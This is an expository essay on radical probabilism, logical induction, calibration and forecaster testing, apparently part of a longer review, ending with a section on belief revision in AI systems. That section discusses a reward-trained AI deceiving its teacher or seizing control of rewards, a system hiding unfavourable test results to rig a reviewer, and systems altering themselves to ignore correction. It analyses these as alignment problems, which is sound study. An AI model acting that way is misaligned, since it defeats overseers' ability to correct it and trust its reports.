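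A person might behave similarly if a friend had an extremely accurate brain scanner. Suppose the friend asks how confident she is in the claim "At ten o'clock tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 0.8." As ten o'clock approaches, if she becomes sure that the claim is true, she has a reason to think it will be false, and vice versa. Her credence can settle only near 0.8, with her unsure what the scanner will show.

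### The self-trust theorem

Reflection fails for these sentences because it conditions on one exact later price. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the exact price with a blurred condition, that the later price is above some level *p*. They measure how far this condition holds with a weight like the one in their conditional theorem. The weight is 0 if the later price is at or below *p*, rises linearly between *p* and *p* + δ, where δ is a small positive number, and is 1 above that. With *p* at 0.70 and δ at 0.05, a later price of 0.69 has weight 0, 0.72 has weight 0.4, and 0.80 has weight 1.

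Let *w*_n be this weight for the sentence φ_n and its price on day *f*(*n*), and let 1(φ_n) be a quantity that equals 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem states that for every logical inductor

E_n[1(φ_n) × *w*_n] ≳ *p*_n × E_n[*w*_n].

The level *p*_n and the margin δ_n may differ from day to day. E_n is again the reasoner's expectation on day *n*, and ≳ means that the left side is at least the right side minus an amount that tends to zero as *n* grows. The theorem holds for any list of sentences that a program can generate efficiently.

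The left side is what the reasoner would pay on day *n* for a ticket that pays *w*_n dollars if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The right side is *p*_n times what it would pay to receive *w*_n dollars whether or not the sentence is true. Suppose it thinks the later price will be 0.90 with probability 0.2 and 0.30 with probability 0.8, and that *p*_n is 0.70. The expected weight is 0.2, so the reasoner must value the ticket at about 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 dollars or more.

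If the expected weight stays above some positive number, we can divide by it to get, roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

If the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95 percent confident of a sentence, it must therefore be at least about 95 percent confident of the sentence under that supposition, even if it currently thinks the sentence unlikely. Self-trust sets only an approximate lower limit on this conditional credence, whereas reflection would fix it exactly.

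The blurred condition is needed because of the sentence that is true exactly when its own later price is below 50 cents. With a sharp condition the theorem would be false, because a later price of 50 cents or more makes the sentence false, so the present credence on that condition should be zero. With the blurred weight and *p* at 0.5, the left side of the theorem is also zero, since the sentence is false whenever the weight is positive. The theorem can still hold because the reasoner learns to expect a later price so close to 50 cents that the weight is almost zero too. On the condition that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents, on either side, the reasoner gives the sentence a credence of about one half.

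Philosophers working on deference to experts arrived at a condition of much the same form. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst and colleagues consider experts who are uncertain whether they deserve to be trusted, for whom reflection breaks down. They replace it with "total trust", which requires that for every quantity X and every level *t*,

E_now[X | E_later(X) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

The "later" estimates here could also be another person's. Total trust, like self-trust, sets a lower limit instead of an exact value, so it allows for an expert who isn't sure of her own opinions. It covers estimates of any quantity, and the conditional theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues implies an approximate version of total trust for quantities between 0 and 1. But total trust uses a sharp condition and allows no error, so nobody can satisfy it for a sentence which says that its own later price will be below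 50 cents. Given a later price of 50 cents or more, that sentence is false, so the present credence in it should be zero, whereas total trust requires at least 50%. Total trust describes how a person should defer to an expert on ordinary questions, while self-trust also has to cover questions about the expert's own answers.

### What trust is worth

Trust in one's later beliefs matters most when deciding whether to act now or think first. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian who expects to conditionalize never lowers her expected utility by waiting for free information, and raises it if the information might change her decision. Skyrms reports that Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Skyrms assumes a form of reflection instead of conditionalization, and extends the theorem to changes of belief about which the person knows almost nothing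 in advance, including cases in which she is "just going to think about some subject matter".

For example, take the woman from the last section whose credence that her friend will accept a job abroad is 0.7 tonight and is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 in the morning. Somebody offers her a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the friend accepts, and she can buy it tonight or in the morning. In the morning she will buy it only if her credence is 0.9. Her expected gains, in cents, are as follows:

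| | If she wakes at 0.9 | If she wakes at 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys tonight, and reflection holds | +30 | −10 | +10 |
| Waits, and reflection holds | +30 | 0 | +15 |
| Waits, but thinks the friend 70 percent likely to accept in either case | +10 | 0 | +5 |

If she satisfies reflection, a night's thought is worth five cents to her, because it might save her from a bad purchase. In the last row she obeys conservation of expected evidence but regards her change of mind as noise, so she sees no benefit in a night's thought, only a 50% chance that it would make her pass up a good purchase. Conservation alone therefore doesn't make thinking worthwhile.

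The general proof uses the fact that the expected value of a person's best option is a convex function of her credences, so the average of its values at two credences is never less than its value midway between them. In the example, the best option is worth nothing up to a credence of 0.6, then gains a cent for every extra 0.01 of credence. The average of the values at 0.9 and 0.5 is 15 cents, while the value at 0.7 is 10 cents. Reflection ensures that the woman can use the values she expects to see in the morning tonight, without adjusting them.

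Skyrms lists several assumptions behind the theorem. The inquiry must not use up what it is meant to test, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The person must also expect to choose well using her later credences, which a compulsive loser would not. And one can't apply the theorem indefinitely, because someone who always accepted another free piece of information before deciding would never decide.

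Good's theorem also depends on how people evaluate their options, and it fails in the decision theory that Jeffrey set out in 1965. In that theory, the value of an act depends on what the act is evidence for as well as on what it causes. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which someone may take a closed box either alone or with an extra thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if she predicted that he would take it alone. Suppose that he can look inside first, and that her predictions are just as reliable for people who look. He knows that once he has looked, he will take the extra thousand whatever he sees. Looking is therefore evidence that the box is empty, so by Jeffrey's theory he should not look. In causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, the theorem still holds.

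For logical inductors, the conditional theorem from the last section yields an approximate counterpart. Suppose that on each day *n* someone offers the reasoner a ticket for *c* dollars that will pay X_n dollars, an amount between 0 and 1. It can buy the ticket at once or wait until day *f*(*n*) and buy a fraction *w* of it, where *w* is the same kind of weight, applied to its later estimate of X_n with *c* as the level. By the conditional theorem, its present estimate of the profit from waiting satisfies

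E_n[(X_n − *c*) × *w*] ≈ E_n[(E_f(n)(X_n) − *c*) × *w*].

The right side can't be negative, because *w* is zero whenever the later estimate is at or below the price. Buying at once would add only the cases where the later estimate is below the price or barely above it, and these either reduce the expected profit or add almost nothing to it. So in the long run the reasoner expects to do at least about as well by thinking first, if thinking costs nothing and the offer stays open.

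### Whose later beliefs

A logical inductor's trust extends only to the series of prices that its algorithm defines. The sentence "the price of φ on day 1,000 will be above 0.7" is an arithmetical claim about what that algorithm would compute, not about what a particular machine will print that day. If a cosmic ray damages the machine's memory, the printed numbers may have nothing to do with the series that the theorem covers, and the theorem gives the reasoner no grounds for believing them. In this respect the pill is no longer a counterexample, because the beliefs it would produce do not belong to the series. But the reasoner needs some other way to find out whether the numbers it sees belong to the series.

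One reasoner may also trust another. In Demski's notation, P trusts Q's opinions on a subject if

P_n(X | Q_n(X) = *y*) = *y*

for claims X about that subject. This says that P defers to Q when both have had the same time to think. P might also defer to Q however long P itself has thought, as a patient might to a specialist. But two reasoners can each be fully rational by the standards of radical probabilism and not trust each other at all. A series that begins P₁, P₂, P₃ and continues Q₄, Q₅ may then be irrational even though both the original series were in good order, because P₃ had no reason to believe what Q₄ would say.

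Two logical inductors need not trust each other on every question, a point made in the comments on Demski's essay to correct the suggestion that any two would recognize each other as good reasoners. They do come to trust each other on empirical matters for which they get enough feedback, though this claim relies on an unpublished theorem. They may still disagree about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The logical induction criterion keeps the limiting price of such a sentence away from zero and one but otherwise leaves it largely open, so one logical inductor might settle near 0.3 and another near 0.8. No proof will decide between them, so the first has no reason to move towards 0.8, even if the second has been running for much longer.

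## Convergence and calibration

Each logical inductor must settle on a price for an undecidable sentence, although two inductors may settle on different prices. By contrast, a simple example from Demski shows that a Bayesian who conditionalizes correctly on every observation can keep changing her mind forever.

### A coin outside the prior

A woman watches somebody toss a fair coin. She is certain that it is biased but doesn't know which way, so she gives a credence of 1/2 to the hypothesis that it lands heads two-thirds of the time and 1/2 to the hypothesis that it does so one-third of the time.

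A head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads as it is if the coin favours tails. Each head therefore doubles her odds on the heads bias, and each tail halves them. After any number of tosses, her odds are

2^(heads − tails) to 1.

With a fair coin, the number of heads minus the number of tails is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often with probability one. At each return, her credence in the heads bias is back at 1/2, and the next toss moves it to 2/3 or 1/3, so her credence never converges.

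The walk also reaches every other whole number infinitely often, and a lead of seven heads puts her odds at 128 to 1. She will therefore swing forever between being more than 99 percent sure that the coin favours heads and more than 99 percent sure that it favours tails. After 10,000 tosses the lead is typically about 80 in one direction or the other, so she is almost certain of a false hypothesis.

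Her predictions are also worse than if she had kept her credence in each hypothesis at 1/2. She would then have given heads a credence of 1/2 on every toss, for a Brier score of 0.25. When she is almost certain of either bias, her credence in heads is close to 2/3 or 1/3, and her average score is about 0.28. Demski thinks the problem is that she takes each new toss as seriously as the last, although by now she should expect any rise in her credence to be reversed.

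### Certain to settle

The woman obeys conservation of expected evidence throughout. By the martingale convergence theorem, anyone who does so is certain that their credences will approach a limit. Skyrms (1995), in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism*, and Zabell, in *It All Adds Up*, apply this reasoning to radical probabilism, where credences need not come from conditionalization.

The standard proof imagines a gambler who trades at the person's prices. He buys a ticket on X when her credence is 0.40 or less, sells it once her credence reaches 0.60, and then repeats. Each completed round earns him at least 20 cents. If her credence never reaches 0.60 after he buys a ticket, he loses at most 40 cents on it. But she regards each of his trades as fair when he makes it, so by her credences his expected profit is zero. The number of rounds she expects him to complete by any given date is therefore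 at most 0.40/0.20, or two. Her credence that he will complete a hundred rounds by then is at most 2 percent, and for a thousand rounds it is at most 0.2 percent.

These limits follow from the three ordinary laws of probability. The conclusion that she is certain he won't complete infinitely many rounds involves infinitely many dates together, so it requires a stronger law, countable additivity. This extends the third law to infinite lists: if no two propositions on the list can both be true, the credence that one of them is true is the sum of the credences in each. Vovk points out in *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) that de Finetti's coherence requirement supports only the finite version. Someone who accepts countable additivity can repeat the argument for every pair of levels and become certain that her credence won't swing back and forth forever between any two of them.

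The woman with the coin is certain that she will settle. She thinks the coin is biased, so she expects one side's lead to grow by about one every three tosses. After each return to even odds, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance of another, so at the start she expects about two returns. A fair coin averages about 79 in its first 10,000 tosses, and she gives at least that many returns a probability of less than one in ten trillion. Her certainty is mistaken, and it follows from her credences alone, whatever the coin is like.

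### The trader who waits for a swing

Logical induction provides a guarantee about the beliefs themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in a logical inductor, the price of every sentence tends to a limit. Suppose that some sentence's price did not. Then there would be a level *p* and a positive amount *c* such that the price fell below *p* − *c* infinitely often and rose above *p* + *c* infinitely often. A trader could buy a ticket whenever the price was below *p* − *c*, sell it when the price was above *p* + *c*, and gain at least 2*c* each time. He would never hold more than one ticket, so he would never risk more than a dollar, but his profit would have no limit. The logical induction criterion rules this out. (Because traders' orders must be continuous, the actual trader buys and sells gradually as the price moves.)

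The trader makes the same trades as the gambler in the martingale proof. That proof uses the woman's expectation of the gambler's earnings, which depends on her opinion of the coin, whereas the second proof uses what the trader would earn from the actual prices, regardless of anyone's opinion about future prices. The second proof doesn't require any form of additivity, because it assigns no probability to the price oscillating forever. It also doesn't require the prices to be coherent along the way, or the true process to be among the hypotheses the reasoner considers (the assumption called realizability).

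The argument requires a permissive view of which bookmakers count. The trader could not make a traditional Dutch book, because if the price falls below *p* − *c* once and never recovers, he is left with a ticket that may be worthless. Demski accepts that the argument doesn't work if one insists on sure profits, and refers readers to Zabell for another route to convergence. A critic can fairly say that endless oscillation counts as irrational here only because the criterion demands more than coherence.

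Convergence is also a weak property. The theorem gives no bound on how long it takes, and if a reasoner kept its price for an undecidable sentence at 0.9 from the first day onward, that price would count as convergent.

### Would a better prior help?

A Bayesian can answer the coin example by blaming the woman's prior, which gave no credence to the coin's being fair. This is a better defence than saying that she doesn't mind how her method behaves in a world she is certain she doesn't live in, which is little help if she does live there. If she had given the fair coin a credence of 1 percent and divided the rest equally between the two biases, each pair of one head and one tail would have multiplied her odds on "fair" against either bias by 9/8. After 100 heads and 100 tails, she would have been 99.9 percent sure that the coin was fair.

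This works because of realizability, the assumption that she gives the true process a positive credence *w*. If that process gives an event probability *r*, her own credence in the event is at least *w* × *r*. She is certain that her credences will settle, so her credence that they won't is zero. The true process must then also give that failure a probability of zero, so her credences will in fact settle with probability one.

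The example depends on the two hypotheses being exactly equally wrong. A reader of Demski's essay asked what would happen if the probability of heads were 0.500001. Heads would eventually pull ahead for good and her credence would converge, but it would take hundreds of billions of tosses for this tiny advantage to outgrow the chance swings. She would then become permanently certain that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, so her predictions would be no better than before.

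Demski's main reply is that one can't be sure of having included the truth, or even a best approximation to it. He imagines the Bayesian switching to Laplace's rule of succession, which covers coins of every bias. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the rule gives the next head a credence of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). But suppose the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the one before. The proportion of heads, and with it the credence, will keep swinging between about 5/6 at the end of each run of heads and about 1/6 at the end of each run of tails. The Bayesian could add hypotheses about long runs, but a critic could then look for a sequence that defeats those.

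She might instead reserve some credence for "none of my hypotheses is right". But this proposition assigns no probability to the next toss landing heads, so she has no likelihood with which to update it. She could separately test her assumption that the tosses are independent. Another reader estimated that about thirty tosses of a coin with such runs would be enough to discredit that assumption. Demski regards tests like this as a useful supplement to Bayesian updating, but they don't show that conditionalization is sufficient by itself.

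The problem is worse for a reasoner modelling the whole world, because the reasoner is part of that world. If two people play rock-paper-scissors, they cannot both model each other perfectly, since each would use the model to win. The Bayesian can answer that neither needs a perfect model. Each could treat the other's moves as random, with probability 1/3 for each move, and converge on this as the best available hypothesis even though it is false. Demski accepts that this works when the prior contains a best hypothesis. If it doesn't, the reasoner is not guaranteed to converge.

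No general-purpose prior is known to guarantee convergence on every sequence of observations. A prior with only one hypothesis converges trivially, and Eisenstat's prior converges for a mathematician who learns from proofs, but neither learns much from patterns. The trolling theorem, with several qualifications, rules out computable priors that converge no matter which logical combinations of facts the reasoner learns. The leading candidate among uncomputable priors is Solomonoff induction, which assigns weight to every computer program that might be generating the data, with more weight on shorter programs. Its predictions are almost as good in total as those of any computable method, even when no program generates the data. But Demski did not know whether its credences about the underlying process always converge, and he suspected that any prior guaranteed to converge on every sequence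 would be either uncomputable or very unintelligent.

### Calibration

A person is calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often the events happen. For example, about 80 percent of the claims to which she gives 80 percent probability should be true. The woman with the coin is badly calibrated, because for long stretches her credence in heads is about 2/3 but only about half of those tosses land heads. As with convergence, she is still certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that any coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes as she goes along is certain of this.

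A trader can profit from poor calibration without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose a reasoner prices each of a series of claims at 80 cents, 90 percent of them turn out to be true, and each is settled before the next comes up. The trader starts with a dollar and each time spends 90 percent of his money on tickets that pay $1 if the claim is true and the rest on tickets that pay $1 if it is false, which cost 20 cents each. A true claim multiplies his money by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and a false one by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. After 100 claims, of which 90 are true, he has about $39. If only 80 had been true, as the prices implied, he would have about a cent. He can never lose more than his dollar, so he exploits any reasoner that keeps making this mistake.

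Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about calibration, called Recurring Calibration, Recurring Unbiasedness and Unbiasedness From Feedback. All three concern an efficiently generated list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. Let *T*_i be 1 if the axioms prove φ_i and 0 if they refute it, and let P_i(φ_i) be the price of the *i*th sentence on day *i*. The theorems use weights *w*_i between 0 and 1, which set how much each sentence counts in judging the reasoner. The weights must add up to infinity, so the test always covers infinitely many sentences.

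For Recurring Calibration, the weights select sentences with prices between two levels *a* and *b*, with a slight blur at the edges. Among these sentences, the proportion of true ones up to day *n* is

F_n = (*w*₁*T*₁ + … + *w*_n*T*_n) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*_n).

If F_n tends to a limit, the limit is between *a* and *b*. If it has no limit, it comes arbitrarily close to this range infinitely often.

Calibration is easy to fake. Given eight claims she knows to be true and two she knows to be false, a forecaster could say 80 percent for all ten and be perfectly calibrated. Recurring Unbiasedness is a stronger result that prevents this. The weights can now be any that a program can efficiently calculate from the day and the prices so far, and the average error is

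B_n = [*w*₁(P₁(φ₁) − *T*₁) + … + *w*_n(P_n(φ_n) − *T*_n)] / (*w*₁ + … + *w*_n).

B_n comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, its limit is zero. If a program can quickly identify the eight true claims in every ten that the forecaster makes, giving weight only to those claims keeps the average error at −0.2, so a logical inductor can't behave as she does.

### When the answers come too late

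Under both of these theorems, the reasoner can still look badly calibrated most of the time. In an example from the same paper, the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster says that the same remote digit of pi is even, with a different digit for each cluster, and nobody can compute the digit until long after the cluster has passed. The reasoner therefore sensibly gives each sentence a probability of 50 percent. If a cluster of a million sentences turns out to be true, at least 90 percent of all the sentences so far are true. If the next ten million are false, that proportion falls to 10 percent or less, and the reasoner looks calibrated only around the time the proportion passes 50 percent.

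The reasoner has made no mistake. The million sentences all depend on one digit, so they amount to one coin toss counted a million times. A trader cannot profit either, because buying a ticket on each sentence before any is settled is a single enormous bet on that digit. Checking the reasoner's conditional credences instead would not fix the measure, even though the reasoner should be certain of the rest of a cluster given one sentence in it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the number of conditions doubles with every sentence. The first nine sentences could already turn out in 512 ways, and small errors in so many conditional credences would swamp any estimate for the tenth.

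The third theorem, Unbiasedness From Feedback, avoids the problem by judging the reasoner on fewer sentences. The weights may be positive only on days *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3) and so on, where a program can calculate each *f*(*n*) in time polynomial in *f*(*n*). These days must be far enough apart that the truth of the sentence for day *f*(*n*) can be computed in time proportional to *f*(*n* + 1), roughly by when the next selected sentence comes up. Under these conditions, B_n tends to zero.

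This may leave very few sentences on which to judge the reasoner. If it takes 2ᵐ steps to find out whether the *m*th sentence is true, one could use sentences 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, but the number of the next would have almost 20,000 digits. The reasoner may still be assigning probabilities to the sentences in between as well as anybody could, but one can't confirm this from its record.

### Betting against a forecaster

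These theorems describe an infinite sequence of prices, but a real forecaster can be checked only against a finite record. Vovk's paper, accepted by *Statistical Science* in November 2025, offers a test that works on finite records. Each day, a player called Forecaster announces probabilities for the entire remaining future, such as every possible pattern of wet and dry days until the end of the month. Vovk does not require Forecaster to conditionalize, because nobody could list in advance everything a forecaster might learn. A weather service, for example, receives data from satellites and stations around the world. Forecaster may also change his mind after spending more time processing old data.

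Vovk first proves that a requirement like Lewis's puts no constraint on how such forecasts change. If Forecaster never gives a possible future a probability of zero, then however much his forecasts change, and whatever the weather does, they could all have come from conditionalizing on further information in a richer set of credences, much as in Diaconis and Zabell's theorem for a single change. No opponent can therefore have a chance of gaining from the changes without also risking a loss.

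So Vovk lets the opponent, Sceptic, risk one dollar but never go into debt. Each day Sceptic buys or sells tickets on possible futures at Forecaster's prices, and the next day he closes his position at the new prices. The last tickets pay out when the final outcome is known. If Forecaster's changes of mind do come from conditionalizing, even on information that nobody else sees, the probability that Sceptic ever turns his dollar into a hundred is at most 1 percent. A large profit is therefore evidence against the forecasts. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) applies the same idea to statistics in general, where the more money Sceptic makes by betting at the stated odds, the stronger the evidence against them.

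The woman with the coin quickly fails this test. Before each toss, Sceptic spends half his money on heads and half on tails at her prices. When her credence in heads is 2/3, a head multiplies his money by 0.75 and a tail by 1.5. After 100 heads and 100 tails, in whatever order they came, he has (9/8)¹⁰⁰ dollars, or about $130,000. The same tosses would have raised her odds on a fair coin by the same factor, if she had considered one. Sceptic wins because he thought of the hypothesis she left out. Without it, or some other good strategy, he might have won nothing, so passing the test against one opponent does not show that a forecaster would pass it against all of them. Logical induction deals with this by testing the reasoner against every efficient trader, though it has to wait for the right one.

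Sceptic can also bet on departures from conditionalization. Suppose that on Mondays Forecaster gives rain on Wednesday a probability of 0.8 if Tuesday is wet, but after a wet Tuesday he always lowers it to 0.6. Each Monday Sceptic sells a ticket that pays $1 if it rains on Wednesday. He sells it for 80 cents, and the sale is called off if Tuesday is dry. If Tuesday is wet, he buys the ticket back for 60 cents. He gains 20 cents and could have lost at most 20. A single gain is weak evidence that Forecaster isn't conditionalizing, because new data might have justified the change. But if Sceptic starts with $1, he has $11 after 50 wet Tuesdays. He would have had at most a one in eleven chance of reaching that sum if Forecaster had been conditionalizing all along.

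In an appendix, Vovk adapts the test to Jeffrey's view that people never learn outcomes with complete certainty. Sceptic can then profit only from changes in Forecaster's prices, because no final outcome ever settles the tickets. Vovk compares the ordinary test to trading in futures contracts, which eventually settle, and the radical probabilist's version to trading in stocks, whose prices can vary forever. He leaves open the question of when his other results carry over to this version. One weakness of the adapted test is that a forecaster who never changed his prices would never lose money to Sceptic, however wrong he was.

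## Belief revision in AI systems

Jeffrey's examples of uncertain evidence came mostly from human perception, such as the draper looking at a cloth by candlelight. An engineer can decide what a machine will count as an observation, so the standard view may be easier to defend for machines than for people. Demski explores this defence in an imagined argument between Jeffrey and a "dogmatic probabilist" who wants to build an artificial intelligence.

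### Certain inputs

The builder sees no reason to give a machine uncertain observations on purpose. A camera may be unreliable, but the machine can still be certain of the numbers it received. It can conditionalize on "the camera reported green" and use what it knows about cameras to work out how likely the cloth is to be green. The machine's processors may also make mistakes, but he would handle these at a lower level, for instance by running each calculation on separate hardware and comparing the results, because reasoning about every possible fault would be an impossible amount of work for the system.

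The candlelight argument relies on the draper having no proposition that captures how the cloth looked. A machine that receives an image as a grid of numbers does have such a proposition, which is a good answer to the argument. To use it, however, the machine needs a probability for that grid if the cloth is green and another if it is blue. Demski points out that its hypotheses must then cover everything that can go wrong between the cloth and the reasoning, and that the usual guarantees for conditionalizing require one of those hypotheses to be true.

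Demski's imagined Jeffrey also thinks that a separate layer of error-checking is inflexible. If a cheap processor gets one calculation in a hundred wrong, the builder's machine might run every calculation three times. A machine that attached a credence of 0.99 to each result could repeat only the calculations where a one percent risk of error mattered. The builder can reply that a Bayesian machine could do this too, by conditionalizing on "the processor returned 'even'". Jeffrey also has to admit that every machine needs some step that turns signals into evidence, since a camera doesn't supply likelihood ratios unless somebody designs it to. Demski likes the idea of doing without this step but has not seen Jeffrey explain how.

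Logical uncertainty provides a better argument for Jeffrey's radical probabilism. When a program returns a digit of pi, the machine receives it just as it would a camera reading, but the digit already followed from what the machine knew. If the builder calls the result an observation, then any step in the machine's own reasoning can count as one, and the term no longer distinguishes that reasoning from information about the outside world. This is a good reason to drop the assumption that a machine should change its beliefs only when its sensors report something, but it doesn't show that the machine's evidence must be uncertain.

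### A teacher who marks the reasoning

If a machine can take evidence about any proposition, a teacher can give it feedback on abstract matters, such as how to think about a problem. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.5 that a step in its argument is sound. Its credence in the conclusion is 0.9 if the step is sound and 0.3 if it isn't, or 0.6 overall. The teacher thinks the step is sound but isn't sure, and enters virtual evidence of 3 to 1 in its favour. This raises the system's credence in both the step and the conclusion to 0.75.

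A standard Bayesian system could reach the same numbers by conditionalizing on "the teacher approved this step", as the owner of the burglar alarm did with his neighbour's call. But it would have to derive the 3 to 1 ratio from its own theory of why the teacher approves of things. If that theory is wrong, the teacher can't correct it directly, because the system will use the same theory to interpret her next remark.

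Demski thinks this is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its outputs. If a teacher rewards honest answers, her rewards fit the hypothesis that honest answers are good, but they fit equally well with the hypothesis that a good answer is whatever she will reward. If she ever rewards a dishonest answer by mistake, the second hypothesis fits better. A system that acted on the second hypothesis would have reason to deceive her or take control of the rewards, and no further reward could count against that hypothesis.

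In 2024 he proposed a remedy in terms of logical induction, which is to let the teacher add any trader she likes to the market. He calls such feedback "complete", because it can bear on anything the system believes. The toy market from earlier shows how this could work. On its second day the price was 0.65, and the teacher can now act in two ways:

| | Total demand | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Without the teacher | (0.8 − *p*) + (0.5 − *p*) | 0.65 |
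| She supports the sentence | (0.8 − *p*) + (0.5 − *p*) + 2(0.95 − *p*) | 0.80 |
| She opposes the first trader | (0.8 − *p*) + (0.5 − *p*) + (*p* − 0.8) | 0.50 |

A person giving feedback to a logical inductor can support a sentence, which raises its price without making it certain. She can also oppose a trader by placing the reverse of every order it makes. This covers every sentence the trader trades in, so she can give feedback against a whole way of reasoning.

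Demski developed the idea in 2025 by arguing that there is no sharp line between predictions and evidence. Someone who buys a ticket at 40 cents is predicting that its price will rise. If she resells it at 60, the sale is evidence that she was right, and it is also the next buyer's prediction. A proof works like a buyer with unlimited money who will pay a dollar for every ticket on the proven sentence. A teacher with a fallible opinion moves the price less. Demski uses "judgement" for anything that can be both a prediction and evidence.

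He expects this to matter most where nobody can check answers reliably. Developers can train a system on mathematics by rewarding correct results, but in philosophy a teacher's verdict on a conclusion may be no more reliable than the arguments for it. He wants systems in which arguments and verdicts can each correct the other.

A buyer who never changes their mind can safely have unlimited money, because they only move money from traders who were wrong to traders who were right. But a teacher does change her mind, and if she had unlimited money and pushed a price to 80 cents on Monday and 30 cents on Tuesday, a trader who foresaw this could make 50 cents a ticket at her expense and use it to gain more influence over later prices. The market would then reward traders for predicting the teacher, which is close to what Demski wanted to avoid. He suggests giving unlimited money only to traders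 who cannot lose money this way, but he has not yet defined the condition exactly.

One reader objected that logical induction concerns beliefs, while a teacher who wants to correct a machine usually cares about its goals. If training rewards a system for accurate predictions and the teacher pushes its prices away from the truth, the system may find a way to avoid her corrections. The reader saw no such conflict if the teacher only chose between predictions that would each come true if the system made them. For example, a machine that does whatever it predicts it will do can correctly predict either that it will stand up or that it will stay seated. Demski replied that even a system that only makes forecasts faces choices like this, because people act on its forecasts. A trusted forecast that a bank will fail, for instance, could cause the bank to fail.

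### Correction and corruption

In 2020 Demski remarked that it can be difficult to tell a continuation of one's own thinking from a disruption of it, and that this has implications for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. He did not say what the implications were, but his proposal about teachers makes the problem more concrete.

A logical inductor could reject the effects of a cosmic ray because a mathematical definition fixed its whole series of prices. But if a teacher can add traders, the series also depends on what she will add. If an intruder added traders from her keyboard, the resulting series would fit the definition just as well. Even the original inductor depended on an outside program to supply its theorems, and the construction assumed that this program was trustworthy.

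Demski calls feedback legitimate if the system ought to trust it. In his proposal, the system accepts all the feedback it has already received but need not trust all the feedback it expects. If it does trust some future feedback, it should act on it now, just as a person who trusts her later opinion should adopt it today. So a system that trusts its teacher and expects her to say soon that staying still is best will stop moving at once. If the teacher doesn't want that, she can plan to tell it to stay still only from the moment she speaks until she says otherwise.

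An AI system should not trust feedback that it could obtain by manipulating the reviewer. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.70 that its plan is safe, and a reviewer is about to assess the plan. If the system shows her all the test results, it expects her feedback to move its credence to 0.90 with probability 2/3 and to 0.30 with probability 1/3, an average of 0.70. If it shows her only the favourable results, it is sure that her feedback will raise its credence to 0.95. If it trusted her feedback in both cases, it would have to think the plan 95 percent likely to be safe on the supposition that it hid the bad results, and so treat hiding them as evidence that the plan is safe. The system should therefore satisfy reflection for an honest review and violate it for a rigged one, as Ulysses did for the beliefs he expected to form under the sirens' song.

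A system that counts too much feedback as legitimate has a reason to manipulate people, while one that counts too little may dismiss a genuine correction, or even alter itself to ignore feedback it expects to consider corrupt. Demski lists as an open question whether any design can remove both incentives.

Maher's objection to restricted forms of reflection is relevant here, because if "legitimate" means whatever the system trusts, a system that ignores its teacher has done nothing wrong by its own standard. The designers could instead define legitimacy by its causes, for example as whatever a particular person types at a particular keyboard, but somebody might have deceived or threatened that person. Demski would have the teacher train the system's idea of legitimacy like any other belief, which requires the system to trust some of her feedback before it has learned what to trust. She must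 also notice and oppose any trader that gains influence by manipulating her. Demski therefore presents complete feedback as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

### Three forecasts at once

Nobody has built a practical AI system on logical induction, but language models, which are programs trained to continue a text, also change their stated probabilities through reasoning. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique called chain of thought, and often end with a different probability from the one they started with. Researchers have tested these probabilities in several ways, and some of the failures they found count as failures only under the standard view.

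One kind of test looks for incoherence at a single time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes such a test for a model's probabilities for P, for Q given P, and for "P and Q". The ratio formula requires the third to be the product of the first two. An imaginary opponent, the arbitrageur, answers the same questions with numbers that obey the formula, and he chooses them so that he beats the forecaster by the same margin whatever happens. Suppose the forecaster's three probabilities are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.30, when the third should be 0.40:

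| | P | Q given P | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Arbitrageur | 0.457 | 0.762 | 0.348 |

Each answer scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so higher scores are better, and the middle question counts only if P is true. Writing F for the forecaster's probabilities, the arbitrageur first calculates

A = (1 − F(P)) / [F(P) × (1 − F(Q | P))]

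B = [(1 − F(Q | P)) × (1 − F(P and Q))] / [F(Q | P) × F(P and Q)],

which here are 5 and about 0.58. His answers for Q given P and for "P and Q" are then

*q* = 1 / (1 + √(B / (A + 1))) and *pq* = 1 / (1 + √(B × (A + 1))),

and dividing the second by the first gives his answer for P. In the example he beats the forecaster by about 0.011 if P and Q are both true, if only P is true, and if P is false. The margin measures how incoherent the three forecasts are. It would be zero if the third forecast were 0.40.

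A failure here violates radical probabilism as well as the standard view, since both require coherence at any one time. Logical induction forbids only a lasting pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. But if a researcher asks the model each question in a separate conversation, the three forecasts may be more like the opinions of three people than of one, and people can disagree without being irrational, as Christensen's example of the married couple shows.

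### Invented patients

Language models can also pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to the model itself. This is called in-context learning, and several researchers had suggested that it approximates conditionalization. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this idea with a condition they call the martingale property. If Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on are the successive records, it requires that for every *k*

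P(Z_n+1 = z | Z₁, …, Z_n) = P(Z_n+k = z | Z₁, …, Z_n).

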